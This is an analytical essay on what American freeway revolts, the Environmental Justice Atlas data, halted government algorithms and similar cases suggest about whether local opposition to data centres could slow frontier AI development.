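# What freeway revolts and other halted infrastructure projects reveal about slowing frontier AI

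## Urban freeways and frontier AI: the background

A freeway revolt is organised local opposition to a planned urban freeway. Historians mostly use the term for campaigns in North American cities between the late 1950s and the 1970s, in which residents, city councils and courts stopped or rerouted roads that highway engineers considered settled. Opponents of nuclear reactors, an American supersonic airliner and a missile-defence system won similar fights around the same time.

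Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of training them. Training requires data centres, which are buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. People who live near them have begun to object. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* described opposition as surging, with many very large sites still on the way.

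### The Interstate programme

An American freeway is a divided road that drivers can join and leave only at interchanges. In 1944 Congress approved a national system of interstate highways of up to 40,000 miles, but set up no programme to pay for building it. State highway departments chose the routes, subject to the approval of a federal administrator. In August 1947 federal officials announced 37,681 miles of main routes, including 2,882 miles through cities. The rest of the allowance went to extra city routes, and in September 1955 the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal road agency, published maps of them in a volume nicknamed the Yellow Book for the colour of its cover. By Weingroff's account in *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966*, the city routes were mapped before Congress had voted the money to build them. The economists Brinkman and Lin note that early national design standards gave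 a city several routes running in towards the business district like spokes, and one or more beltways around the outside.

President Dwight Eisenhower signed the Federal-Aid Highway Act, which funded the interstate system, on 29 June 1956. Congress enlarged the system to 41,000 miles, authorised about $25 billion in yearly sums from fiscal 1957 to fiscal 1969, and said it intended the states to finish construction over about thirteen years, according to the text and notes in the National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)*. The federal government would pay 90 per cent of the cost.

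Hardly anyone in Washington opposed the interstate highway bill. The Senate passed it by 89 votes to 1, and the one dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, objected to a rise in the petrol tax. Weingroff finds no opposition to the system itself in the congressional debates of 1955 and 1956. City officials wanted the roads because they expected them to relieve congestion and revive downtown business. Private transit companies asked only for an exemption from the petrol tax. The railways had more to lose than most, but they thought the programme too popular to stop and pressed instead for higher taxes on lorries. Congress declared early completion "essential to the national interest" and put the word "Defense" into the system's name.

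In November 1956 John Volpe, the interim Federal Highway Administrator, warned state officials not to compromise when they met local opposition to a segment, because the programme mattered to the whole nation. *Building the Interstate* (Mertz and Ritter, 2017) summarises the speech. (By 1969 Volpe was Secretary of Transportation and was cancelling urban segments himself.) By June 1957 the Bureau had approved 80 per cent of the locations within the original 40,000 miles. Less than a quarter of the system would follow existing highways, so the states had to acquire land on a scale new to them, often by compulsory purchase.

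At a conference in Hartford, Connecticut, in September 1957, the writer Lewis Mumford mocked the federal administrators for their confidence, and the sceptics came to agree that the government should suspend the city routes until each city had a proper land-use plan. William Bugge, president of the state highway officials' association, called the idea of a two-year moratorium on building "a bit ridiculous". Rising costs were a more serious threat. They exceeded the first estimates, and the programme's funding nearly collapsed before Congress raised more revenue in 1961. After that, in Weingroff's judgement, completion of the system "was never again in doubt". He was writing for the government's own highway magazine, but the mileage supports his judgement. About 10,440 miles were open in January 1961 and some 24,000 by April 1967. The network, which had grown to 42,500 miles, was mostly complete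 by 1973, four years after the original date.

### The revolts, 1959 to 1973

Opposition in the cities grew while all this mileage was opening. The historian Mohl (2008), in *The Interstates and the Cities*, follows it from San Francisco to the federal government, and the main dates are these:

- January 1959: San Francisco's Board of Supervisors votes against the freeways in the city's master plan.
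- 1962: Congress requires states to plan urban roads together with local governments, with effect from July 1965.
- Mid-1960s: the revolt reaches several dozen cities, among them Baltimore, Memphis, Nashville, New Orleans, Seattle and Washington, D.C.
- 1966: Congress restricts federally funded roads through parks and historic sites. It also creates a Department of Transportation, whose secretary takes over from the Bureau of Public Roads the final decision on where Interstates go.
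- 1968: the department requires two public hearings on Interstate routes, and Congress requires states to provide replacement housing before they acquire property.
- 1969: the department cancels the Three Sisters Bridge in Washington and the Riverfront Expressway in New Orleans.
- 1970: Governor Francis Sargent of Massachusetts halts highway building in the Boston area. Federal agencies must now study the environmental effects of their construction projects.
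- 1971: the US Supreme Court sends the dispute over a Memphis park back to a lower court, and the department later drops the route.
- 1973: Congress allows local communities to give up a planned freeway and receive equivalent federal money for public transport.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running a huge quantity of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its output. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts recent frontier training at around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one such calculation every second, the job would take about 400 million years. Developers finish in a reasonable time by using hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, each performing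 trillions of calculations a second.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models in December 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models and build on a similar scale. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but are some months behind the American leaders.

The chips are packed together in data centres, where much of the equipment is there to remove their heat. Data centre size is usually measured in electrical power, and one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, supplies very roughly a million American homes. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI, lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site in operation. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San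 Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment. It reckons that about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top few sites could easily be different.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

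Electricity is the input AI developers struggle to get fast enough. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand. In the United States it uses only a few per cent of the electricity consumed each year, but grid connections are scarce, so developers have turned to generating their own power on site, typically from natural gas. In November 2026 Anthropic took over orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

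Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a data centre typically cost about $29 billion per gigawatt of total power in late 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to get $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the total is more than twice what Congress authorised in 1956 for thirteen years of Interstate construction. That was $25 billion, or something like $300 billion today, since American consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold.

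AI developers can use data centres they don't own. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). State highway departments had no similar market for leasing finished roads.

The remaining inputs are people and the models themselves. Researchers and engineers can do most of the work of designing models and running experiments from any office with a good connection to the chips. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to a data centre in another country, and once a company publishes the file, nobody can recall the copies.

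Data centres and their power supplies are the part of frontier AI that has neighbours, as freeways did. They take up land, need permits, strain local grids and sometimes burn gas near people's houses. Residents can complain to a county board, and some local governments have imposed temporary bans. Chip factories have neighbours too, but the most advanced ones are mostly in Taiwan, outside the control of American local governments. Investment, staff and trained models do not need planning approval.

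### Segments, systems and what "slowing" means

A segment is one road, plant or data centre, and the system is the whole network or industry it belongs to. The freeway revolts were fights over segments. Mohl estimates that the hardest unfinished urban stretches of the Interstates in 1967 probably totalled fewer than 300 miles, under 1 per cent of the planned system. Their share of the mileage understates their share of the cost, because urban roads were more expensive to build. In the government's 1961 estimate, an urban mile cost $3,658,000 on average and a rural mile $639,000, and urban roads made up 45 per cent of the cost of the remaining work. Even so, residents of New Orleans could win their fight completely while the national programme continued almost as planned.

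Blocking one AI data centre may affect the whole system even less than blocking one stretch of freeway did. An expressway along the New Orleans riverfront could only be built in New Orleans, but a data centre can be built in a great many places with land and power. Ostrovsky notes that developers could also link several sites by fibre-optic cable and train a single model across them. Epoch AI follows 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of about half a per cent each. The largest sites hold far more than that, but refusing any one of them would still leave nearly all of the world's capacity in place.

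"Slowing" AI is also less definite than stopping a road. It could mean building fewer data centres, or building the same number later. It could mean that developers train new models later, because they lack computing power or because they choose or are obliged to wait. Or it could mean that developers limit who may use the models they have already built.

One of these can happen without the others. Data centres answer users' questions as well as training models, so a shortage of them might lead to higher prices or rationed access without delaying the next model. At each of the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), training the final versions of models took less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. Most of the rest went on experiments and on models that the company never released. A developer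 short of capacity could cut those first and still finish its main training run, though presumably with fewer new ideas for the next one. The cost of training a model of any given ability is also falling quickly, which weakens the effect of limits on building data centres. A rule on release could hold back a finished model for months without delaying any construction.

Construction delays do have some effect. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. It is harder to say how much such delays slow the development of the models themselves.

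People disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Some see delay as time to make a dangerous technology safer. Others point to the benefits that would arrive later, and AI companies warn that an energy shortage could make the United States lose its lead over China. The history of freeways cannot settle this disagreement, but it suggests conditions that may explain why some projects stopped and others did not: whether some institution had the power to refuse, who was paying and could withdraw, how early the opposition came, and how plainly people could see the harm. The question is which of these conditions hold for frontier AI.

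## Stopped, delayed, rerouted or reshaped: what the revolts did to the network

Opponents of an urban freeway could win any of four things, and it is easy to call all of them "stopping the road":

- Stopped: the authorities give up the segment and build no equivalent road on another line.
- Delayed: the road opens on roughly the planned line, but later than it would have without the opposition.
- Rerouted: a road that does the same job opens on a different line.
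- Reshaped: the road opens on the planned line in another form, for instance in a tunnel, or at ground level where engineers had wanted a viaduct.

Many projects had more than one of these outcomes. Interstate 66, which runs west from Washington through northern Virginia, was both delayed and rerouted. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) recounts that residents of Arlington and Falls Church objected, lawsuits held up construction until the late 1970s, and the finished road deviated a long way from the route on the 1955 map. In Memphis, federal officials did not formally remove the disputed park route from the Interstate map until January 1981, nearly ten years after the Supreme Court's ruling. For most of that time, nobody could have said with confidence whether the road was delayed or cancelled.

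Whether a revolt stopped construction also depends on whether one looks at a single segment or the whole Interstate system. San Francisco gave up three Interstate routes totalling 17.4 miles. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Withdrawal-Substitution Program*, officials put the mileage towards the Century Freeway in Los Angeles, and $50.8 million left over from San Francisco became available for a bypass around Tampa. Counting only the first neighbourhood's victory leaves out the losses of people in the path of a moved road.

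The same terms apply to data centres. A county that refuses a campus has stopped that project. If the developer builds the same capacity in another county, the project has been rerouted, perhaps with some delay. If the developer agrees to install quieter cooling equipment, the project has been reshaped, which may be all the neighbours wanted but does not change the pace of AI.

### Mileage withdrawn

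Between 1974 and 1989 the federal government approved 50 withdrawals of planned Interstate segments, under a law that let states and cities exchange an unbuilt road for other transport money. The Federal Highway Administration counted 343 withdrawn miles, or 0.8 per cent of the 42,500-mile system, with an estimated cost of $9.771 billion. States gave up another 93.6 miles under a 1968 provision that let them trade an unwanted segment for a new one elsewhere. Together the two programmes removed about 1 per cent of the system.

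The states got 481 miles of new Interstate in exchange for the 93.6 miles, because Congress had added mileage to the pool. Even after subtracting everything withdrawn under both programmes, these additions left the Interstate system about 45 miles longer. The new mileage was mostly in different sorts of places, such as the 187 miles of Interstate 49 through Louisiana and a 75-mile road south of Rochester, New York.

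The withdrawals look larger when measured in dollars. They averaged about $28 million a mile, and the 4.3-mile Westway in Manhattan alone accounted for $1.6 billion. But more than half of the replacement funds, $8.2 billion of $14.9 billion, went to other highway projects.

The list is a rough guide to what protesters achieved. It includes some bus lanes in Portland, Oregon, on a road that was otherwise complete. It counts some miles twice, because when one state gave up mileage, officials reassigned it to cities such as Indianapolis and Omaha, which then gave it up too. But it leaves out roads that officials moved, postponed or redesigned, and freeways that were never part of the Interstate system.

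The total is so small partly because the revolts grew strong after work had begun on most of the network. By the end of 1967, more than three-quarters of the originally designated mileage was open or under construction (Brinkman and Lin 2020, *Early Interstate Policy and Its Effects on Central Cities*).

### Planned routes and built routes

Brinkman and Lin compared the freeways built in 50 cities with the 1955 Yellow Book maps to capture rerouted roads as well as cancelled ones. For each census tract, a small area that usually holds a few thousand people, they measured the distance to the nearest freeway on the map and to the nearest freeway built. They then calculated the correlation between the two distances within each city. It would be 1 if builders had followed the maps exactly, and moving or dropping a road lowers it.

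For tracts whose nearest freeway opened between 1955 and 1957, the correlation between planned and built routes was above 0.95. By 1993 it had fallen to 0.86. The fall was steeper within ten miles of city centres, from 0.85 to 0.68, while builders in the outer suburbs mostly kept to the plan. The 1993 figures cover all segments open by then, including the early ones, so the later roads alone presumably departed further from the plan than 0.86 suggests.

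Brinkman and Lin have no systematic record of where and when people protested, so they cannot tie a particular change of route to a particular protest. Their evidence that protest mattered is that departures from plan were concentrated in the central districts where opposition was strongest, and grew as federal law gave residents more say. The main rival explanation is that states built the easy segments first and left the difficult ones, whose routes would have changed anyway. When Brinkman and Lin asked the highway historian Richard Weingroff about this, he said that nobody in 1955 and 1956 foresaw the urban battles, so nobody rushed to build city segments ahead of them. He also said that many states began with rural mileage because it was easier. That gives the rival explanation limited support, because Brinkman and Lin compare freeways within metropolitan areas.

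The method also doesn't distinguish stopped roads from rerouted ones, and it would count a road put in a tunnel along its planned route as a perfect match.

The kinds of neighbourhoods that got freeways also changed. For 14,930 tracts, Brinkman and Lin estimated how well a tract's characteristics in 1950 predicted whether a freeway would run through it, both as planned on the 1955 maps and as built by each later year. They compared tracts within the same metropolitan area and controlled for distance from the centre, slope, and nearby rivers, railways and parks.

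Densely populated tracts were less likely to get a freeway, and over time well-educated tracts became less likely to get one too. The locations of the earliest freeways showed no relation to education. By 1967, a tract whose share of college graduates was one standard deviation above the local average was 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a freeway. For scale, freeways had reached 26 per cent of all tracts by 1993.

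On the 1955 maps, Black neighbourhoods were no more likely to be in a freeway's path than white ones with similar education, income and density. But by 1966, an all-Black neighbourhood was over 6 percentage points more likely to have a freeway than an otherwise similar all-white one. Household income and house prices predicted little about where freeways went after accounting for race and education.

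The education result is firmer than the race estimate, which is only just distinguishable from zero in the 1993 data. But holding education and income constant probably understates the effect of race, since discrimination kept both down for Black families in 1950.

Mohl, taking a harsher view, argues that state and local officials deliberately used expressways to destroy low-income and especially Black neighbourhoods, and that most cities routinely sent them through Black districts. The finding about the 1955 maps is in some tension with his argument, but according to their official title, the maps showed only the "general location" of the roads. State highway departments chose the actual streets with local officials, and Mohl finds the bias in those choices.

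Brinkman and Lin offer two possible reasons for the shift. Land in poorly educated or Black neighbourhoods may have cost less to buy. Their residents may also have been less able to use the new hearings and reviews, which favoured people with lawyers and time. Builders were certainly looking for easier routes. In 1960 a tract by a river or an old railway was about 2.5 percentage points more likely than others to have an Interstate, and by 1970 the gap was about 6 points.

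### New Orleans: the riverfront and Claiborne Avenue

Freeways were planned on both sides of the French Quarter, the oldest district in New Orleans, and only one of the two was stopped. Robert Moses, the New York road builder, proposed the first in 1946, an elevated expressway between the Quarter and the Mississippi. The second was a stretch of Interstate 10 over North Claiborne Avenue in Tremé, one of the oldest Black neighbourhoods in the country.

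Officials at one point treated the riverfront road and the Claiborne leg of Interstate 10 as alternatives. Weingroff (2023), in *The Battles of New Orleans*, quotes a May 1961 memo in which a federal engineer, G. M. Williams, wrote that the simplest way to bring the riverfront road into the Interstate system would be to shift the Claiborne leg to the river. The state had programmed nothing for that leg beyond preliminary engineering or land purchases. In 1964 another engineer found a way to include the riverfront road without moving the Claiborne leg, by taking mileage from a planned bypass in the north of the state. From then on the plan was to build both.

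Work on Claiborne Avenue started in 1966. Until then, hundreds of oaks had lined the street, and families had lived above its shops and restaurants (Mieleszko, 2025, *What We Lost When We Built the Claiborne Expressway*).

The French Quarter's defenders were better placed. They included local property and business owners and experienced preservationists. William Borah, one of the defenders, recalled in TriPod's *The Second Battle Of New Orleans* that they set out to make the road a national scandal because city and state officials wanted it. Secretary of the Interior Stewart Udall heard their case and declared in December 1965 that the district had national historic significance.

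The plan for the riverfront road changed before the government cancelled it. Federal officials approved an elevated version in January 1966, but began to consider a ground-level road after a public meeting in 1967. The Federal Highway Administrator, Lowell Bridwell, approved the ground-level version, which would have cost $12.4 million more than the viaduct, on 17 January 1969, three days before he left office. His approval lasted less than two weeks because the new Advisory Council on Historic Preservation had not yet had its legal chance to comment. In July the Transportation Secretary, John Volpe, cancelled the road.

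People close to the decision explain it differently. The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation's *Riverfront Expressway* (2018) credits the council's strong recommendation against the project and determined local opposition. Weingroff reports that the council preferred a sunken road and asked Volpe to find out whether there was any alternative. In notes for a press conference, Volpe said his main reasons were excessive cost, the safety of the levee protecting the city, and the delay lawsuits would bring. The *New York Times* reporter William Blair suspected a political favour. Hale Boggs, a New Orleans congressman, had just helped the Nixon administration win a tax vote by 210 to 205, and the mileage allotted to the riverfront road went to a beltway he wanted.

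Opponents took that beltway to court too, and in 1977 the government withdrew 34 miles of it and reassigned them to Interstate 49 in Louisiana. By then, the fight over three and a half miles of freeway beside the French Quarter had contributed to two other freeway plans.

The Claiborne route was on the Interstate map before the French Quarter's road, and builders had started on it three years before Volpe's decision, so the French Quarter did not push its road onto Tremé. Tremé was harmed partly because construction began several months before President Johnson signed the historic preservation act that later helped the French Quarter.

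The Claiborne road is still there. In 2023 the federal government awarded $500,000 for it from a programme meant to repair the harm past roads did, WWNO (2023) reported. The state planned to remove a few ramps and put a market under the rest of the road, according to Streetsblog USA's *Red State, Red Tape* (2024), which argues for demolishing the road.

### Miami: Overtown

Overtown was the centre of Black Miami. In 1950 it housed 45 per cent of the county's Black population and had 389 businesses. An early route for Interstate 95 would have followed a railway line and missed the heart of the neighbourhood, but the road that opened went through it.

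Accounts differ slightly on why the route changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that planners gave in to pressure and that nobody held a public hearing in Overtown. An account of research at Florida International University, *FIU Study Concludes That Expressways had Devestating Impact on Overtown*, adds that officials had failed to secure the land along the railway. Either way, any success for the people along the railway line came with a much larger loss a short distance inland.

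The university's researchers, Dluhy, Cattan and colleagues, measured that loss in *The Historical Impacts of Transportation Projects on the Overtown Community* (1998). Overtown had close to 33,000 residents in 1960. Over the next ten years, expressways and urban renewal, the clearance of districts that officials considered slums, forced out nearly 12,000 people, and another 4,830 left for other reasons. In that decade the neighbourhood lost 51.2 per cent of its population and a third of its businesses. When the researchers reported in 1998, it had just under 8,000 people and 41 businesses. Sidney Wong, one of the team, puts the population loss when the Interstate was built lower, at 40 per cent.

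Overtown's decline had other causes besides the freeway. Better-off families had been leaving since the late 1940s, as mortgages became available to Black buyers elsewhere in the county, and the figures do not separate the effect of the expressways from that of urban renewal. To gauge what would have happened without these projects, Dluhy and colleagues looked at similar minority neighbourhoods that had not been through them, in Miami and five other southern cities. Those neighbourhoods had steadier or growing populations, more home ownership and faster-growing incomes. The researchers describe the match as imperfect, but the same difference appeared in every city. They think Overtown might have declined slowly anyway, but that the loss was too fast for it to recover.

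### Was stopping a road a good thing?

Knowing that opponents stopped a road isn't enough to judge whether stopping it was good. That also depends on what the road would have done, including for people who lived far from it.

Brinkman and Lin have the most careful estimates of the local harm, based on neighbourhoods in 64 metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2010. Within two and a half miles of the city centre, a tract one mile from a freeway grew about 27 per cent more than a tract right beside one, and the population of the freeway-side tracts fell by about half. More than five miles out, places near a freeway tended to grow faster than those further away. They think this is because people in central neighbourhoods could already get to work easily, so they gained little from a freeway to make up for the noise, the fumes and the barrier across their streets. Suburban residents had the same nuisance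 but also got a much quicker journey.

To measure the effect on welfare, they modelled where people lived and worked in the Chicago area in 2000. If a neighbourhood had short commutes but few residents, the model rated it a less pleasant place to live. The model put quality of life 18 per cent lower beside a freeway, an effect that had almost vanished at 2.4 miles. They then estimated that burying every freeway in the region, while still carrying all the traffic, would benefit residents by the equivalent of about 5 per cent of their income, or 2 to 10 per cent depending on the assumptions. About half of the gain came from removing the barrier alone. Using travel surveys from Detroit, they had found that new freeways reduced short trips between the neighbourhoods on either side by about 20 per cent.

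A rougher check comes from San Francisco, which demolished two short freeways that few commuters travelled far on. Brinkman and Lin cite an estimate that prices of adjacent houses rose by 7 to 13 per cent after the demolitions.

None of this measures the value of cancelling a freeway, because the hypothetical tunnels keep the road's benefits and cancelling the road would lose them. Brinkman and Lin think that freeways probably brought net benefits to regions and to the country, and that the programme would have done better if planners had routed freeways further from downtowns or softened their effects from the start. Their evidence is stronger for reshaping roads in central cities than for refusing them everywhere. Even burying freeways is worth the cost only in some areas. Within five miles of the centre of Chicago, the benefit is about $1.6 billion a mile, far above the $320–667 million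 a mile that comparable projects cost, but the average across the whole region is $296 million a mile.

Streetsblog NYC's *Book Excerpt Special* (2025), drawn from a book by Benjamin Schneider, notes that many of the places that escaped freeways were already wealthy and white, such as Beverly Hills and Brookline. In Washington, by contrast, the owners of 1,400 demolished homes each lost nearly half a million dollars in equity. That sum depends on what the houses would be worth now, which partly reflects how well the surviving neighbourhoods have done.

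The effects of halting a technology can depend heavily on what replaces it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity within a few years. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate that mainly coal-fired plants and imported electricity filled the gap. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution, and thought the closures would be worth this only if the risk or cost of a nuclear accident were much higher than the usual estimates.

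Germany's reactor closures are only loosely comparable to the freeway revolts. The reactors were already running, so closing them wasted more than declining to build them would have, and the demand for electricity remained. A city that turned down a freeway could accept slower journeys or put the money into public transport. A company that cannot build a data centre in one county still wants the computing power, so whether refusing it does any good depends partly on where the company goes next and what fuel supplies its electricity there.

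## How often opposition stops a project

The best-known freeway revolts are the ones that won. San Francisco, Memphis and the French Quarter of New Orleans appear in most accounts because residents there beat a highway department. Those accounts explain a lot about how winning campaigns worked, but not how many other campaigns did the same things and lost.

### Selecting on the outcome

Choosing cases because they ended a certain way, then looking for what they have in common, is a mistake statisticians call selecting on the outcome. Suppose companies propose an unpopular plant in each of 100 towns, and ten of the plants never get built. A historian studies those ten and finds that residents hired a lawyer in eight of them, which makes lawyers look like the key to winning.

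Whether towns with lawyers won more often depends on how many of the 90 losing towns also hired them. If 80 of the 100 towns hired lawyers, 8 of those 80 won, which is 10 per cent. Two of the 20 towns without lawyers also won, which is the same rate, so having a lawyer was not associated with winning. If only 20 towns hired lawyers, 8 of those 20 won, or 40 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other 80.

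Counting the defeats as well gives a base rate, the share of cases in a group that succeeded. The group is called the reference class. Here it is 100 towns with an unpopular plant, and the base rate is 10 per cent.

A base rate still doesn't show that opposition caused any cancellations. If companies dropped ten plants in 100 towns where residents objected, and also dropped ten for lack of money in 100 similar towns where nobody objected, then opposition had no effect on average. Residents in ten of the first 100 towns would still sincerely believe they had won.

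The evidence on cancelled roads is not enough to calculate how often freeway revolts succeeded. The withdrawn segments came to about 1 per cent of the Interstate system, but that is a share of all planned mileage, much of which nobody contested. Some researchers have included campaigns that failed in small comparisons, such as the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's study of anti-nuclear movements in four countries. Larger counts come from other kinds of project.

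### Mines, dams, power stations and roads

*Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,743 conflicts from the Environmental Justice Atlas, an online database that academics and campaign groups set up in 2011. Each entry is a conflict over a particular project or activity, such as a mine, dam, landfill or road. Researchers, journalists and activists submit the cases, and a team at the Autonomous University of Barcelona checks them against published sources. Half of the conflicts began in 2008 or later.

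The atlas counts a project as cancelled if the government or the company stopped it at any stage. It records temporary suspensions and negotiated changes, such as a new pipeline route, separately. It also lists company withdrawals separately, because another company may take over the project. By this definition, 306 of the 2,743 projects, or 11 per cent, were cancelled. About 10 per cent of the conflicts led to a negotiated change.

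The cancellation rate varied with what the opponents did:

| What opponents did | Conflicts | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Began before construction or operation | 1,011 | 17.3% |
| Began during construction or operation | 1,011 | 8.5% |
| Began after feeling the harm, to seek reparations | 511 | 7.2% |
| Used fewer than five forms of protest | 902 | 7.2% |
| Used five to nine forms | 1,383 | 12.1% |
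| Used ten or more forms | 458 | 16.2% |
| Neither sued nor objected to the environmental assessment | 1,218 | 9.2% |
| Sued only | 806 | 11.5% |
| Objected to the assessment only | 305 | 12.1% |
| Sued and objected | 414 | 15.5% |
| Began early, used ten or more forms, sued and objected | 101 | 26.7% |

Opponents in many countries can file formal objections to a project's environmental assessment, the official study of its likely effects. Suing without objecting was associated with only a slightly higher cancellation rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Courts sided with opponents in 454 conflicts and against them in 259, but winning often led to compensation or a new study, and the project went ahead.

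Campaigners are most likely to quote the bottom row, but it covers only 101 conflicts, so the true cancellation rate for campaigns of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 36 per cent. Even these campaigns failed to get the project cancelled about three times out of four.

Scheidel and colleagues give sensible reasons why early opposition should help. Before construction there are more chances to intervene, the developer has spent less money, and there is more time to work out alternatives. But projects at the planning stage are also less secure. Some fail for lack of finance or customers whether or not anyone protests, and if someone did protest, the atlas would still list them as cancelled.

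The link between varied tactics and success has a similar weakness. A campaign that lasts ten years has time to try petitions, marches, blockades and lawsuits, and it may last that long because the developer was struggling from the start. Well-documented conflicts probably also have more tactics recorded than obscure ones. Scheidel and colleagues compared groups of conflicts without adjusting for the country, the type of project or the opponents' resources. They acknowledge that other factors, such as the political climate, affect who wins.

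A bigger problem is that the definition of a cancelled project leaves out why the project stopped. Scheidel and colleagues write that protesters "contributed to halt" projects in 11 per cent of cases, which is a stronger claim than their definition supports. The 11 per cent is better read as an upper limit on the average effect of opposition. Opposition raised the chance of cancellation by 11 percentage points if all 306 cancelled projects would otherwise have gone ahead, and by less if some would have failed anyway. The limit could rise, since many of the conflicts were still going on when the researchers counted them.

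They also warn that their sample is not representative. Nobody knows how many environmental conflicts there are, and people submit the ones they have heard of. The atlas is likely to miss villages that gave up after a week, which would make the rate too high, and villages that got their way after one angry meeting, which would make it too low. Communities that never mobilised are mostly missing too, so there is no way to measure what would have happened to similar projects without opposition.

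The rate may also not apply well to American data centres because many of the conflicts took place in very different settings. Only 540 were in high-income countries, and in 13 per cent of all the conflicts at least one of the project's opponents was killed.

### Energy projects, with delay counted

*Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper, 2020), led by one of the same researchers, also used the atlas, mapping 649 cases of resistance to fossil-fuel and low-carbon energy projects. More than a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed.

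That is over twice the rate Scheidel and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from the wider definition, though energy projects may also be easier to stop than mines or plantations. The wider definition is more relevant to slowing AI but harder to interpret. Big energy projects often run late without any protesters, so a delay to a project with opponents is weak evidence that they caused it. A suspension might last a few days or several years, and both count equally in the combined rate.

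### Government algorithms

Governments have halted software projects too. For *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. These programs make decisions or help officials make them, such as which benefit claims look fraudulent, which children may be at risk, and where to send the police. The researchers asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and official documents. By late 2020 they had found 61 cases, 33 in North America and the rest in Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

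Agencies dropped three of the 61 systems during development, nine after a trial, and 31 after putting them into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any official use, though some of the police forces concerned may have already tried the technology.

For each case Redden and colleagues listed everything that seemed to have influenced the decision, so the categories overlap:

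- officials' own doubts about whether the system worked: 31 cases
- criticism or protest by civil society groups: 26
- critical reporting in the media: 24
- legal action: 19, including nine in which city councils voted for a ban
- official concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination: 13
- a critical review by a government body: 12

Protest was present in 26 of the 61 cancellations on this list, or 43 per cent. This does not mean that protest works 43 per cent of the time. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of systems that faced protest and carried on, and hardly any government published a list of the systems it used.

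Among the reasons, doubts about effectiveness came up more often than protest did. The two are probably connected, since critics and reporters often found the errors. Their findings could also take a long time to have any effect. Australia's "robodebt" system, which wrongly told welfare recipients that they owed money, ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage, lawsuits and a campaign against it.

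Most of these victories only stopped an organization from using a program, and the firm that wrote it can usually go on selling it to others. A company withdrew its own product in only three of the 61 cases. In one of them, Clearview AI stopped offering facial recognition in Canada after the country's privacy commissioners investigated it.

### Attempts to build a record for AI

A few researchers have looked for past cases that resemble AI as a whole. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarised three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at the research group AI Impacts. The group was looking for technologies that some people had strong reasons to pursue but that they avoided or approached cautiously. The three were:

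- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion a year. He thinks climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented the research that would show whether it is safe.
- Nuclear power, which Italy banned and which safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, by his estimate.
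- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially if regulations back them up, and that scientists have a lot of influence while a field is young. Korzekwa also concludes that limiting the use of a technology tends to slow its development, because builders don't get the practice that normally brings costs down.

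These cases prove that restraint happens, even when the stakes are large. They can't show how often, because the project set out to find restraint and nobody listed the tempting technologies that people went ahead with.

Korzekwa himself questions how far the cases apply to AI, mainly because the gains from geoengineering or faster vaccines would have gone to society at large. It is therefore unclear whether any single company was much tempted, whereas AI companies expect to earn the gains themselves. He adds that the taboo on geoengineering took hold early, while AI already had a large body of research and many people with careers in it. Inspectors could also struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. And if one powerful system could endanger everybody, restraint as patchy as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

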